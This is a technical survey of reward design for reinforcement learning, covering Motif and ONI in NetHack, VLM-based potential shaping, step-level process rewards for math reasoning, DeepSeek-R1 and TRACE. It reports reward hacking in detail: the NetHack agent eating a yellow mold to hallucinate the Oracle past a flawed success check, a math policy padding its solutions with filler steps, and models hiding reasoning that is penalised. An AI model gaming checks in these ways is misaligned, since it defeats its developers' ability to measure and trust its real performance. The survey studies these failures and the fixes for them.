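A reward written as code needs variables to compute with, and Eureka took them from the simulator's source code. In the video game NetHack, much of the useful information comes as English text. The player leads a character down through a randomly generated dungeon with hundreds of kinds of monsters, and a line on the screen reports events such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!" In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) had a language model compare pairs of these messages, fitted a reward model to its choices, and trained an agent on the resulting reward. The language model only judges which of two events is better for the player, and it does this without playing the game or seeing the map or the list of actions.

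### From captions to a reward

NetHack shows a message on 10% to 20% of its screens. Motif treats the message as the screen's caption, and a screen without a message has an empty caption. The steps are:

1. Klissarov and colleagues trained a standard NetHack agent on the game score for a billion steps, ten times over, and saved 100 episodes every 100 million steps. From these games they drew 500,000 pairs of screens, without the actions or rewards.
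2. Llama 2, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, received the two captions of each pair. The prompt asked it to recall what it knew about NetHack and to prefer agents that raise the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going downstairs. It then analysed both captions and answered 1, 2 or None.
3. A small network that reads a caption letter by letter learned to score captions with the Bradley–Terry loss. An answer of None counts as half a vote for each caption, which pulls their scores together.
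4. The researchers rescaled the scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, set those below the median to zero, and divided the rest by a count.
5. PPO trained a new agent on this reward, alone or added to the game's own.

If *m* is a message, *s*(*m*) its rescaled score, and *N*(*m*) the number of times it has appeared in the current episode, the reward for a message above the median is

$$r_{\text{int}}(m) = \frac{s(m)}{N(m)^3}$$

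A message with a score of 2 earns 2 the first time, 0.25 the second time and 0.07 the third. Even endless repetition would bring the total to only 2.4, so a loop like the bicycle rider's earns little. Training failed without the count. Llama 2 favoured messages about armour and weapons, but the agent had no command for using these items and kept going back to them in loops.

Researchers call a reward of this kind intrinsic, and they call the game's own reward extrinsic. Motif adds the two with fixed weights:

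$$r = \alpha_1\, r_{\text{int}} + \alpha_2\, r_{\text{game}}$$

The first weight was 0.1. The second was 0.1 when the game reward was the score and 10 in tasks that give a single reward of 50 for reaching the goal. In those tasks, reaching the goal adds 500 to the weighted reward, and the first sighting of a message that scores 2 adds 0.2.

The labelling takes a lot of compute but happens only once. Klissarov and colleagues estimate in their code repository that Llama 2 needs about 72 GPU hours to label 100,000 pairs, and they expect that many pairs to be enough to roughly reproduce most of their results.

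### Against the game score and novelty bonuses

An agent trained only on Motif's reward ended with a higher game score than one trained on the score itself, and an agent trained on the sum of both rewards scored higher still. Klissarov and colleagues show this in learning curves averaged over ten runs, and write that Motif sometimes doubled the performance of the agent that had supplied the captions.

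The prompt helps explain this result, because it names three ways to raise the score. Motif also did well without these hints, though less well than with them. A likely reason is that Llama 2 ranks events higher when they tend to lead to something good later. "You find a hidden door." is among the messages with the highest reward, so the agent gets a reward when it finds the door and not only when it reaches what lies behind it. The agent trained on the score hurried downstairs and met monsters too strong for it, while the Motif agent stayed alive longer and killed more monsters.

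The agents also differed in how often they killed the pet that accompanies the player. Killing the pet earns points and stops it from killing monsters that the agent could have scored on. The score-trained agent killed its pet in 99.4% of games, compared with 33.4% for the Motif agent, whose rate had a spread of 25 percentage points between runs.

The usual aid to exploration is a novelty bonus, which rewards an agent for observations unlike those it has met before. Klissarov and colleagues tested three such methods, called RND, NovelD and E3B, and none of them clearly raised the game score. The other tasks pay only for reaching a certain place:

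- To reach the second dungeon level, Motif needed less training than RND, but RND had the higher final success rate.
- For the third and fourth levels, the game reward alone and RND both had a success rate of zero, and Motif made significant progress. Some of the other bonuses also helped on the fourth.
- In the Oracle task, the agent must find a character called the Oracle, who lives below the fifth level in one branch of the dungeon. Motif's reward added to the game's succeeded about 30% of the time. No novelty bonus made meaningful progress, and neither did a control that gave every message the same value.

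Changing one sentence of the prompt changed how the agent played. Compared with a prompt without hints, asking the language model to prefer gold raised the gold collected by 106%, asking it to prefer combat raised kills by 150%, and asking it to prefer going down raised descents by only 17%.

### Finding the Oracle on the first level

The researchers watched the successful games and saw that the agent almost never went past the first level. D'Oro explains in *wireheading and misalignment by composition on nethack* that the task's success check uses only the symbols on the screen, and counts the task as solved if the Oracle's symbol is next to the player's.

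The agent waited on the first level, often for thousands of turns, until a monster called a yellow mold appeared. It killed the mold and ate the corpse, a hallucinogen that makes monsters look like random other creatures. The agent then let a monster come close and survived its attacks without hitting back until the game drew that monster as the Oracle. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the case among 26 first-hand accounts of unexpected behaviour in AI systems.

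The reward is 50 for both the real Oracle and the hallucinated one, so training favours whichever succeeds more often. If the way down worked in one game in ten and the mold worked in three games in ten, their average rewards would be 5 and 15.

Neither reward produced this behaviour alone. The agent learned nothing when trained on only the game's reward, and never found the Oracle. It played sensibly when trained on only Motif's reward, but still didn't find the Oracle. Klissarov and colleagues call this effect misalignment by composition, in which rewards that lead to aligned behaviour when optimised separately lead to misaligned behaviour when optimised together.

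The name overstates the role of adding the two rewards together. The Oracle check alone ranks hallucinating above simply failing to find the Oracle, so it was already misspecified. It looked harmless because an agent trained on it alone never became good enough to exploit it. D'Oro's account supports this. He describes the two separate behaviours as "either an incompetent or a competent one", and says that Motif's reward gave the agent the abilities it needed to exploit the check. One of those abilities may be killing things and standing over the remains. Motif's reward probably encouraged this, since two of the highest-scoring messages in the paper are questions about whether to eat a corpse on the floor. The paper doesn't test whether this helped the agent exploit the check.

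Two further experiments help locate the fault. In the first, the researchers counted success only if the agent was not hallucinating. Motif still found the Oracle, though less often, so the flawed check had allowed an easier route to success but not the only one. In the second, they kept the original check and reworded the prompt, asking Llama 2 to comment on its uncertainty and replacing the word "description" with "message". The agent trained on the resulting preferences went down the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle.

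The change of wording determined which of the two occurred, but it made no significant difference to the game score. This is worrying because a developer who compared the prompts by score would have had no reason to prefer one to the other.

D'Oro suspects that chat assistants, which are also trained on sums of several rewards, could go wrong in the same way. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is only partly similar, because the thumbs-up signal probably favoured flattery even by itself.

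### Labelling while the agent plays: ONI

Motif is meant for tasks whose reward is too rare to learn from, but its captions come from agents trained for a billion steps on the game score, which is a frequent reward. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) removed the need for this earlier training in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*. Their system, ONI, sends captions to a language model while PPO runs and updates the reward as the labels come back.

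The game runs far faster than the language model can read. Over 2 billion steps, which took 19 to 20 hours, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters labelled about 810,000 captions, or 0.04% of the observations. Training never waits for a label, and the newest captions go first. Zheng and colleagues tried three ways of turning the labels into a reward, each combined with Motif's division by the cube of the count:

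- Retrieval stores a label of helpful or unhelpful for each caption and pays 1 whenever a helpful one appears again. Captions without a label pay nothing.
- Classification trains a network on the same labels, so that it can also judge new captions.
- Ranking compares pairs of captions, as Motif does.

Classification matched Motif on every task except the Oracle. Retrieval did nearly as well, and ranking did not significantly improve on classification. When the researchers kept only 1% of the labels, retrieval did much worse, while classification did about as well as before. Zheng and colleagues kept the Oracle task but warned that agents can hack it. Motif's lead on that task is hard to interpret because it may only mean that Motif's agent hallucinated more often.

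One of their baselines raises doubts about how much the language model contributes. It uses no language model and instead scores a caption by how closely its words resemble those of the goal, according to a fixed table of word meanings. With the same division by the count, it matched or nearly matched Motif and ONI on these tasks. Without that division, its success rate on the three single-goal tasks was zero. Motif's control, which gave all messages equal value, had failed on the Oracle, so some selection of messages seems necessary, but a crude one is enough early in the game.

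The baseline failed on goals that use the same words in opposite ways. Zheng and colleagues trained it once to collect gold and avoid combat, and once to fight and avoid gold. The two resulting agents behaved almost identically, whereas ONI's agents followed their respective goals.

### Captions, preferences and the sum

Some of these weaknesses come from the captions. The reward network takes only one line of text as input, so "You see here a runed dagger." earns the same reward whether the character is healthy or dying. Early NetHack also repeats its messages so often that a lookup table does nearly as well as a trained classifier, so results there are weak evidence about environments with more varied text. The method also needs a source of captions, either the environment itself or a second model.

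Llama 2's preferences were also flawed. Klissarov and colleagues noticed a general bias towards longer messages, similar to the length bias of reward models for chat. The prompt's wording also affected the preferences. Only the 70-billion-parameter version's preferences consistently led agents to the Oracle. Newer models may not have this problem, since Zheng and colleagues found no significant difference between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on the score and Oracle tasks. However, a better judge would not have fixed the Oracle check.

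Using the scores as a reward causes other problems. Setting everything below the median to zero removes noise, but it also removes any penalty for events that Llama 2 scored low. For example, the agent isn't penalized for kicking a kitten, even though "You kick the kitten." is among the lowest-scoring messages. More importantly, Motif rewards events directly, which can change which policy is best. Dividing by the count reduces this risk but doesn't rule it out.

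The potential-based shaping of Ng, Harada and Russell does rule it out, under the conditions given earlier, but NetHack's messages make poor potentials because a potential has to describe a lasting state and a message disappears after a moment. Suppose "You find a hidden door." had a potential of 1 and an empty caption had a potential of 0, with a discount of 0.99. The agent would gain 0.99 when the message appeared and lose 1 at the next empty caption.

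### Potentials from pictures

A camera image of a robot and a half-open drawer does describe a lasting state. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, asked a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, to compare two images from a simulated robot arm and decide which was closer to a goal such as "Open a drawer." They fitted a preference model *u* to the answers with the Bradley–Terry loss and turned its output into a potential:

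$$\Phi(s) = 0.9\,\sigma(u(s)), \qquad \Phi = 0 \text{ in terminal states}$$

The agent receives the task's own reward plus the usual potential difference. The goal gives a reward of 1 per step, so with the potential capped at 0.9, a step that reaches the goal and ends the task still gives a total reward of at least 0.1.

Every 4,000 steps, the vision-language model labels 20 new pairs of images and the potential improves. The guarantee that the best policy stays the same also holds when the potential changes during training. The agent is trained with soft actor-critic, which learns from stored experience, so the researchers recompute the stored rewards after each update to the potential.

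They compared the method with the goal reward alone, with a hand-written reward that uses the exact positions of objects, and with RL-VLM-F, Wang and colleagues' earlier method, which uses the preference model's output directly as a reward. They added the goal reward to RL-VLM-F to make the comparison fair. Each result comes from five runs. They measured label accuracy separately, on all 10,000 ordered pairs of 100 images per task. Always choosing the second image would be right 49.5% of the time.

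| Task | Labels correct (%) | Second image chosen (%) | Output added directly (RL-VLM-F) | Output used as a potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 59.4 | 80.9 | hinders learning | faster than the hand-written reward |
| Open a window | 54.7 | 93.6 | helps | helps |
| Open a drawer | 47.7 | 93.4 | worse than the goal reward alone | helps slightly |
| Open a door | 48.5 | 88.6 | worse than the goal reward alone | helps slightly |
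| Open a microwave | 75.3 | 39.5 | helps | helps |
| Turn on a burner | 70.2 | 40.8 | hinders learning | helps |
| Flip a light switch | 60.4 | 55.9 | hinders learning | helps |

The first four tasks used Ovis2 and the last three used Qwen3-VL. Adding the output directly failed on the burner task, where 70% of the labels were correct, but worked on the window task, where 55% were correct. Overall label accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether direct addition is safe.

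Ovis2 mostly just picked the second image. The random order of the pairs limits the harm, because such answers cancel out in the fit. If Ovis2 chose the second image both times whenever it gave contradictory answers to the two orders of a pair on the button task, then it judged only about 38% of the pairs consistently, but got about three quarters of those right.

Müller and Kudenko tested noise directly by replacing the vision-language model on the door task with a labeller that knew the true distances, then flipping a fixed share of its answers. Learning became faster once 60% of the labels were correct. With fewer than half correct, the agent tended to start more slowly than with the goal reward alone, because the potential steered it away from the door. It eventually learned the task even with every label wrong.

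Averaged over 20 runs per setting, every shaped version outperformed the goal reward alone, including the one with only wrong labels. Müller and Kudenko suggest that any shaping may make the agent explore more. If so, some of the benefit in the other tasks may also come from added exploration rather than from the accuracy of the vision-language model's labels for drawers and microwaves.

They describe the method as inherently resilient against reward hacking, but this is true only of the reward it adds. In their tasks the goal reward was correct because the simulator records where the drawer is. A potential added to NetHack's Oracle check would have preserved the best policy under that check, even if that policy was to eat the yellow mold.

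## Scoring each step of a mathematical solution

In mathematics, as in Müller and Kudenko's simulator, the main reward can be correct, because a program can compare the final answer with the known one. But a solution with a small mistake in its last line gets the same reward of zero as one that made no sense from the start. A process reward model scores every step, so it can score the two differently.

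In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024), Jiaxuan Gao, Xu and colleagues tested whether such scores help PPO. (This is not the Gao who measured over-optimisation.) Their models are now small and old, but the experiment revealed a mechanism that later methods still have to guard against.

### What a step's label measures

Paying people to mark every step of every solution is expensive. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes the Math-Shepherd method, which instead uses a second language model, the completer, to take the solution up to a given step and finish it several times. The step's label is the fraction of these attempts that reach the known answer, so six successes in eight give 0.75.

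Jiaxuan Gao's team used a more lenient version, in which a step counts as correct if any of eight attempts to finish the solution from that step succeeds. If the completer succeeds 10% of the time, the step has a 57% chance of counting as correct. If it succeeds 25% of the time, the chance is 90%.

Both versions measure whether the solution can still succeed, not whether the step contributed anything. If a sentence that adds nothing follows three good steps, the completer can finish the solution about as well as before, so the sentence will usually get a good label.

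### The outcome model added nothing and the process model did harm

The policy was Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It trained on questions from a public collection called MathInstruct, and the test was MATH, a set of competition problems. Let *s*ₖ be the process reward model's score for step *k*, between 0 and 1, and let *C* be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Before the KL penalty, the reward for a solution with *K* steps was

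$$R = 5\,C + \sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k$$

In a parallel run, an outcome reward model replaced the sum with a single estimate of whether the whole solution was correct.

PPO on the correctness reward alone raised accuracy on MATH from 24.90% to 30.58%. With the outcome reward model added, accuracy was 30.57%. This isn't surprising, since the outcome model only estimates whether the answer is correct, which a program already checks. With the process reward model added, accuracy was 11.16% after one pass through the training questions, less than half of what it had been before training, and later passes made it worse. Solutions grew longer and had more and more steps.

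In one solution that Jiaxuan Gao and colleagues print, the task is to find the tenth term of 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, …. The first five steps are "Understand pattern.", "Find known numbers.", "Establish formula.", "Plug numbers into formula." and "Solve.", with scores from 0.98 down to 0.93. A long run of filler follows. The last three steps are an emoji, "ready" and "nothing", which score 0.20, 0.12 and 0.13. The whole solution has a return of 146.42.

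The five opening steps contribute 4.78 to that. At 0.13 each, a hundred filler steps earn 13, and 39 of them earn slightly more than a correct answer. No step can score above 1, so the part the paper leaves out must contain at least 137 more steps, even if the final answer was correct.

The three printed filler steps scored low, but the researchers found that the process reward model gives some empty or repeated steps high scores. Even a more accurate model would not have stopped filler from raising the sum. The lowest possible score is 0, so no step can reduce the sum, and a filler step that scored 0.02 would still have added to it. In the terms used earlier, the summed reward is misspecified. The high scores for the opening steps are a related problem. "Establish formula." contains no mathematics, but a completer can still solve the problem after it, so 0.96 may be an accurate prediction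 of its label.

The KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.1, did not prevent this. A filler step that scores 0.13 still adds to the total reward after the penalty as long as its log-ratio is below 1.3. Once a text has begun to repeat itself, the reference model likely also assigns a high probability to further repetition, which would keep the log-ratio small.

To confirm the mechanism, the researchers took a correct solution to a word problem about baseball cards and padded it by hand with nonsense steps or copies of a middle step. Both kinds of padding raised the summed reward far above the original's. Subtracting a constant penalty per step did not fix this. Dividing the sum by the number of steps also failed, because a solution padded with enough copies of its last sentence still scored higher than the original.

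### Clip and Delta

The team proposed two changes to the step rewards. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and removes anything above zero:

$$r_k^{\text{Clip}} = \min(s_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

Delta pays each step the difference between its own score and the next one's. The last step gets nothing, because the correctness reward already covers it:

$$r_k^{\text{Delta}} = \begin{cases} s_k - s_{k+1} & k < K-1 \\ s_{K-1} & k = K-1 \\ 0 & k = K \end{cases}$$

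The table applies Clip and Delta to the eight printed steps, treating those steps as the complete solution. The paper gives no value for η, so the 0.95 used here is only an example. The last column applies Clip first and then Delta.

| Step | Score | Clip | Delta | Clip, then Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand pattern. | 0.98 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Find known numbers. | 0.97 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Establish formula. | 0.96 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
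| Plug numbers into formula. | 0.94 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Solve. | 0.93 | −0.02 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| (emoji) | 0.20 | −0.75 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| ready | 0.12 | −0.83 | 0.12 | −0.83 |
| nothing | 0.13 | −0.82 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 5.23 | −2.43 | 0.98 | 0 |

With Clip, the sum can never exceed 0, and a hundred filler steps at 0.13 lose 82 points instead of gaining 13. But the sum has no fixed lower bound, so Clip can heavily penalise a long, honest solution. If the process reward model gives each of 14 sound steps on a hard problem an uncertain 0.5, the solution loses 6.3 points and ends at −1.3 even with a correct answer. That is lower than the −0.85 for a wrong guess made in a single step that scores 0.1.

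With Delta, every score except the first cancels, so the sum equals *s*₁ and lies between 0 and 1 however long the solution is. With both Delta and clipping, the sum is the clipped score of the first step, which lies between −η and 0.

The 0.73 for "Solve." looks odd, since it seems to reward that step for what comes after it. But PPO credits a step with all the reward from that point on, and under Delta this adds up to the step's own score plus the correctness reward. Later filler therefore can't raise the credit of earlier steps. A small incentive to pad remains, because a filler step before the end gets 0.13 more credit than finishing does. Applying Clip first makes the filler's score negative and removes this incentive. The team compared the variants on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct:

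| Reward | Accuracy, greedy (%) | Accuracy, sampled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| plus step scores, first pass | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| plus normalised step scores, second pass | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| plus normalised step scores, fifth pass | 12.36 | 12.84 |
| plus Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| plus Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| plus Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

Combining Clip and Delta gave the best greedy accuracy, measured with the model always writing its most probable next token. Clip alone gave the best sampled accuracy, measured with the model drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities. Standard normalisation of the scores only delayed the collapse.

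The researchers then trained six models with Clip and Delta combined. The next table compares accuracy after training on correctness alone (left of each arrow) with accuracy after training on correctness plus the refined step rewards (right). GSM8K is a set of school word problems.

| Model | MATH, greedy (%) | MATH, sampled (%) | GSM8K, sampled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 30.6 → 31.4 | 27.1 → 28.2 | 65.5 → 66.2 |
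| Qwen2-Math-1.5B | 70.3 → 70.9 | 66.3 → 68.1 | 83.9 → 84.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 76.3 → 76.8 | 74.2 → 74.6 | 85.8 → 86.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 60.1 → 60.5 | 56.4 → 58.2 | 86.8 → 87.3 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 76.4 → 76.0 | 73.1 → 74.1 | 90.1 → 90.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 83.2 → 83.4 | 80.0 → 81.2 | 95.1 → 95.1 |

On average, the step rewards added 0.4 points to greedy accuracy and 1.2 points to sampled accuracy on MATH, and 0.4 points on GSM8K. The paper's main results table shows much larger gains, up to 28 points, because it compares trained models with untrained ones, and the correctness reward accounts for most of that difference. MATH has 5,000 test problems, so chance alone moves a score near 30% by about 0.65 points, and the paper doesn't report how much scores varied between runs. Clip and Delta clearly stopped the collapse, but there is only thin evidence that step scores then teach the policy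 anything beyond what the correctness reward does. That evidence is strongest for sampled answers on MATH, where all six models improved.

### Step rewards that sum to zero

Delta resembles potential-based shaping, but the cancellation leaves the score of the first step, which depends on what the policy writes, instead of an amount fixed by the question. *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) removes this remainder with two methods from earlier work on shaping.

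Generalized Reward Matching (GRM) cancels each shaping reward by subtracting it again elsewhere in the same episode. In the general form that *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives, a step may subtract only rewards paid up to that point. Forbes's team relaxes this for language models and subtracts the mean over the whole solution:

$$F'_t = F_t - \bar{F}$$

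Here *F*ₜ is the process reward for step *t*. The mean of the eight printed scores is 0.65, so the reward is now 0.33 for "Understand pattern." and −0.52 for "nothing", and the eight rewards add up to zero. The total reward of any solution then equals its correctness reward.

Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS) changes process rewards only when they would rank a solution incorrectly. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and the best process return available from some point in a solution is 4. If a correct solution collects only 2 in process rewards from there on, ADOPS adds 2, bringing its total to 5. It reduces a wrong solution's reward only if that solution would otherwise reach 5. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), this preserves some harmless shaping rewards that GRM would cancel. For example, a shaping reward that simply repeats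 the task's own reward cannot change the best policy, so ADOPS leaves it as it is.

The published test uses an existing dataset, VersaPRM, with about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 questions from many subjects. Each line of a solution is labelled 1 (good) or −1 (poor). Negative labels discourage obvious filler, but a wrong solution with 12 plausible lines still earns 12, while a correct one with four good lines earns 4 + 1 = 5. Forbes and colleagues computed every solution's total reward under each method and checked whether the highest-scoring solutions to each question were correct. The figures are percentages of all solutions.

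| Solutions | Original reward | Delta | GRM | ADOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with the highest total | 7.4 | 51.6 | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| Correct, below the highest total | 44.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wrong, with the highest total | 3.2 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wrong, below the highest total | 44.6 | 34.2 | 47.8 | 47.8 |

Under the original reward, about 30% of top-ranked solutions are wrong (3.2 of 10.6 points). The 44.8% figure for correct solutions below the highest total overstates the problem, because it includes solutions outscored only by longer correct ones. The zeros for GRM follow algebraically, because if the process rewards sum to zero, only correctness can affect the ranking.

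The test puts Delta at some disadvantage because it gives a correct answer a weight of only 1. A correct solution with a poor first line therefore totals 0, while a wrong solution with a good first line totals 1. With the weight of 5 that Jiaxuan Gao's team used, the totals would be 4 and 1, and Delta could not rank a wrong answer above a correct one to the same question. Some of Delta's 13.5% may also come from questions for which the dataset has no correct solution.

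The source is a three-page extended abstract from the AAMAS conference, and it omits the proofs it mentions. Forbes's team did not train a policy on any of these rewards, so the table shows which incentives exist but not how training with PPO would turn out. Whether GRM speeds up learning is an open question. Standard GRPO uses only a response's total reward, so step rewards that sum to zero would have no effect. They can help only in an algorithm that credits steps separately, as PPO does.

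### DeepSeek-R1 and the case for rules

DeepSeek avoided the problem by leaving learned rewards out of its reasoning training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training R1-Zero with GRPO from a pre-trained model of 671 billion parameters. The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and to putting the reasoning and answer in the required format. A program checked accuracy by comparing the final answer with the correct one or running the code against test cases. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

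The report explains that learned reward models, whether they score outcomes or steps, are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training, and that retraining them takes computing power and complicates the process. The supplement to the version in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), lists three objections to process reward models in particular:

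- It is hard to say what counts as a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labels don't scale.
- A learned process reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking".

The third objection is stronger than the evidence for it. It cites the over-optimisation study described earlier, which tested reward models that score whole responses. The supplement doesn't describe in detail any failed training run that used a process reward model. It does say that its list of failures doesn't mean such methods can't work, and that process reward models are good at picking the best of several finished answers.

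DeepSeek documents reward hacking in a different part of the training, where it used a learned reward for helpfulness. The reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. For the final R1 model, DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second reinforcement-learning stage.

The length of the runs also supports DeepSeek's caution. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with a KL coefficient of only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. Little therefore kept the policy near its starting point. Pan, Liang and Lin explain in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) that the further a policy moves, the more a learned reward model has to extrapolate.

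R1-Zero's style of reasoning also makes individual steps hard to score. Its solutions ran to thousands of tokens, and it learned to stop, reconsider and correct itself. According to the supplement, later text may revise or contradict earlier text, which makes the final reward hard to predict from a partial response. This point is about PPO's value network, but it applies equally to a process reward model, which may penalise a mistake that later steps correct.

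According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), scoring a model's written reasoning may improve performance when the pressure is light, but heavy penalties for undesirable reasoning teach the model to hide that reasoning behind harmless-looking text.

### A case where step scores helped

*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) reports clearer gains from a method called PROGRS. The policy was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and a fixed 7-billion-parameter process reward model estimated the chance of success after each step. PROGRS groups the steps in threes, marks down groups whose scores fluctuate, and averages over the groups. The resulting score *S* can't exceed 1, and filler lowers it.

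The score then enters GRPO's advantage in a way that depends on the final answer:

$$A_i = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + \lambda\,\tilde{S}_i$$

The adjusted score of a correct solution is *S*, and that of a wrong solution is *S* minus the average *S* of all the wrong solutions to the same question. In the paper's example, a tidy solution assumes four variables are equal and arrives at a maximum of 3/4, when the true maximum is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. The process reward model gives this solution 0.736, but the wrong solutions in its group average 0.643, so its adjusted score is only 0.093.

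| Test | Correctness only, 16 rollouts per question (%) | PROGRS (%) | PROGRS rollouts per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 69.7 | 74.9 | 8 |
| AMC 2023 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 8 |
| MinervaMath | 18.8 | 23.6 | 4 |

These are averages over ten random seeds. The correctness-only runs used DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

The subtraction changes the expected gradient, although Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that it only reduces noise. Their argument would hold if they subtracted the same number from every solution, but they subtract it only from the wrong ones. A constant bonus for wrong answers pushes the policy towards them, and the subtraction removes that push, which is a better reason for using it than the one in the paper. Its practical effect is less clear, because PROGRS scored the same with and without it on the 2024 examination that DeepSeek also used.

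Some of the gain probably comes from questions on which every rollout fails. These questions give GRPO no training signal when only correctness is rewarded, whereas PROGRS still ranks the attempts. But the process reward model's scores alone determine the update on these questions, so training would do the least there to correct a policy that had learned to write fluent wrong solutions.

PROGRS differs from the failed run of 2024 mainly in how it combines the scores. The earlier run added them up, so longer solutions earned more reward, while PROGRS averages them and gives wrong answers no net bonus. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes another method, which credits each step with the lowest score from that step onward instead of the sum of those scores, and reports that this substantially reduces hacking. For the solution about the tenth term, the lowest printed score is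 0.12, and adding filler could not raise that minimum.

The contrast with DeepSeek has more to do with scale. In PROGRS, the judge had more than four times as many parameters as the policy, and solutions averaged 12 to 18 steps. DeepSeek had no larger model to judge R1-Zero, whose solutions could run to 65,536 tokens. When DeepSeek trained smaller models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, from scratch on correctness alone, they did not improve meaningfully and tended to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer. Step scores may therefore be most useful for small models that rarely reach a correct answer on their own.

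For large models, the main difficulty is using a fixed reward model. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes PRIME, a method that derives step rewards from outcome labels and keeps updating the reward model on the policy's own rollouts. PRIME therefore needs no step labels, and its reward model has to extrapolate less, but it requires the continual retraining that DeepSeek wanted to avoid.

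## Scoring each tool call of a search agent: TRACE

DeepSeek objected to process reward models partly because general reasoning has no obvious unit to count as a step. A search agent's rollout has such a unit, the tool call, because each call ends with output that the policy did not write. In *TRACE*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained search agents on questions that need evidence from several documents. The agent could make up to 60 tool calls. Apart from a small bonus for format, it received a reward only at the end, if its answer matched the known one.

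GRPO gives every call in a rollout the same advantage. Suppose an agent opens the right document on its third call, but misreads a later page and answers wrongly. If exactly one of the other seven rollouts for that question succeeds, the agent's rollout gets an advantage of −0.38, and the update makes both the useful third call and the later mistake less likely.

The problem grows as rollouts get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment and puts agents' rollouts at 10 to more than 100 turns. A turn is one response from the policy and the output that follows it. In one coding set-up, rollouts averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

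### How training over many turns collapses

Multi-turn training can also be unstable. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models with PPO and GRPO on tasks of up to five turns. On a gambling task and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, performance improved and then collapsed, later with PPO than with GRPO. GRPO was more stable on Frozen Lake, where the agent crosses slippery ice and chance makes the value of a position hard to predict. Both methods kept improving on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the starting model already did well.

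Wang and colleagues call the collapse an Echo Trap. Early in training on the gambling task, the policy reasoned about the options in varied ways, but later it wrote nearly the same phrases every time. The spread of rewards among rollouts for the same prompt often shrank before performance fell. On Frozen Lake with PPO, the spread dropped at step 40 and the average reward at step 90. On Sokoban the two fell together near step 10, so a drop in the spread doesn't always give early warning. Runs seldom recovered after the gradient spiked.

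Their main remedy was to train only on the prompts with the widest spread of rewards. On Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping the top 75% of prompts delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping the top half prevented it. The filtering helped less with GRPO.

The reward for success also did little to sustain reasoning. On Sokoban, the written reasoning fell from an average of 307 tokens to 90 over 200 steps, and some rollouts earned high rewards with reasoning that did not match the state of the game. Wang and colleagues suggest finer-grained rewards as a possible solution. Filtering has a drawback too, because it discards questions on which every rollout fails, as often happens with hard search questions early in training.

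### From the answer's probability to a reward

TRACE gets a signal even from those questions by measuring whether each tool call made the correct answer easier to predict. It cuts the rollout after every tool output. Let *S*₀ be the prompt and *S*ₖ everything up to and including the output of call *k*. A frozen copy of the starting policy then computes the average log-probability of the correct answer's *n* tokens:

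$$\bar\ell_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y^*_j \mid S_k,\, y^*_{<j})$$

The frozen model generates nothing and gives no verdict on the call. It only supplies the probability of an answer that the training program already knows. If the answer is certain, the average is 0, and otherwise it is negative. The distance from certainty, plus a small offset ε, is the remaining gap:

$$d_k = -\bar\ell_k + \varepsilon$$

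The value of a state is the logarithm of how much the gap has shrunk since the start, and the credit for a call is the change in value:

$$V(S_k) = \log\frac{d_0}{d_k}, \qquad \delta_k = V(S_k) - V(S_{k-1}) = \log\frac{d_{k-1}}{d_k}$$

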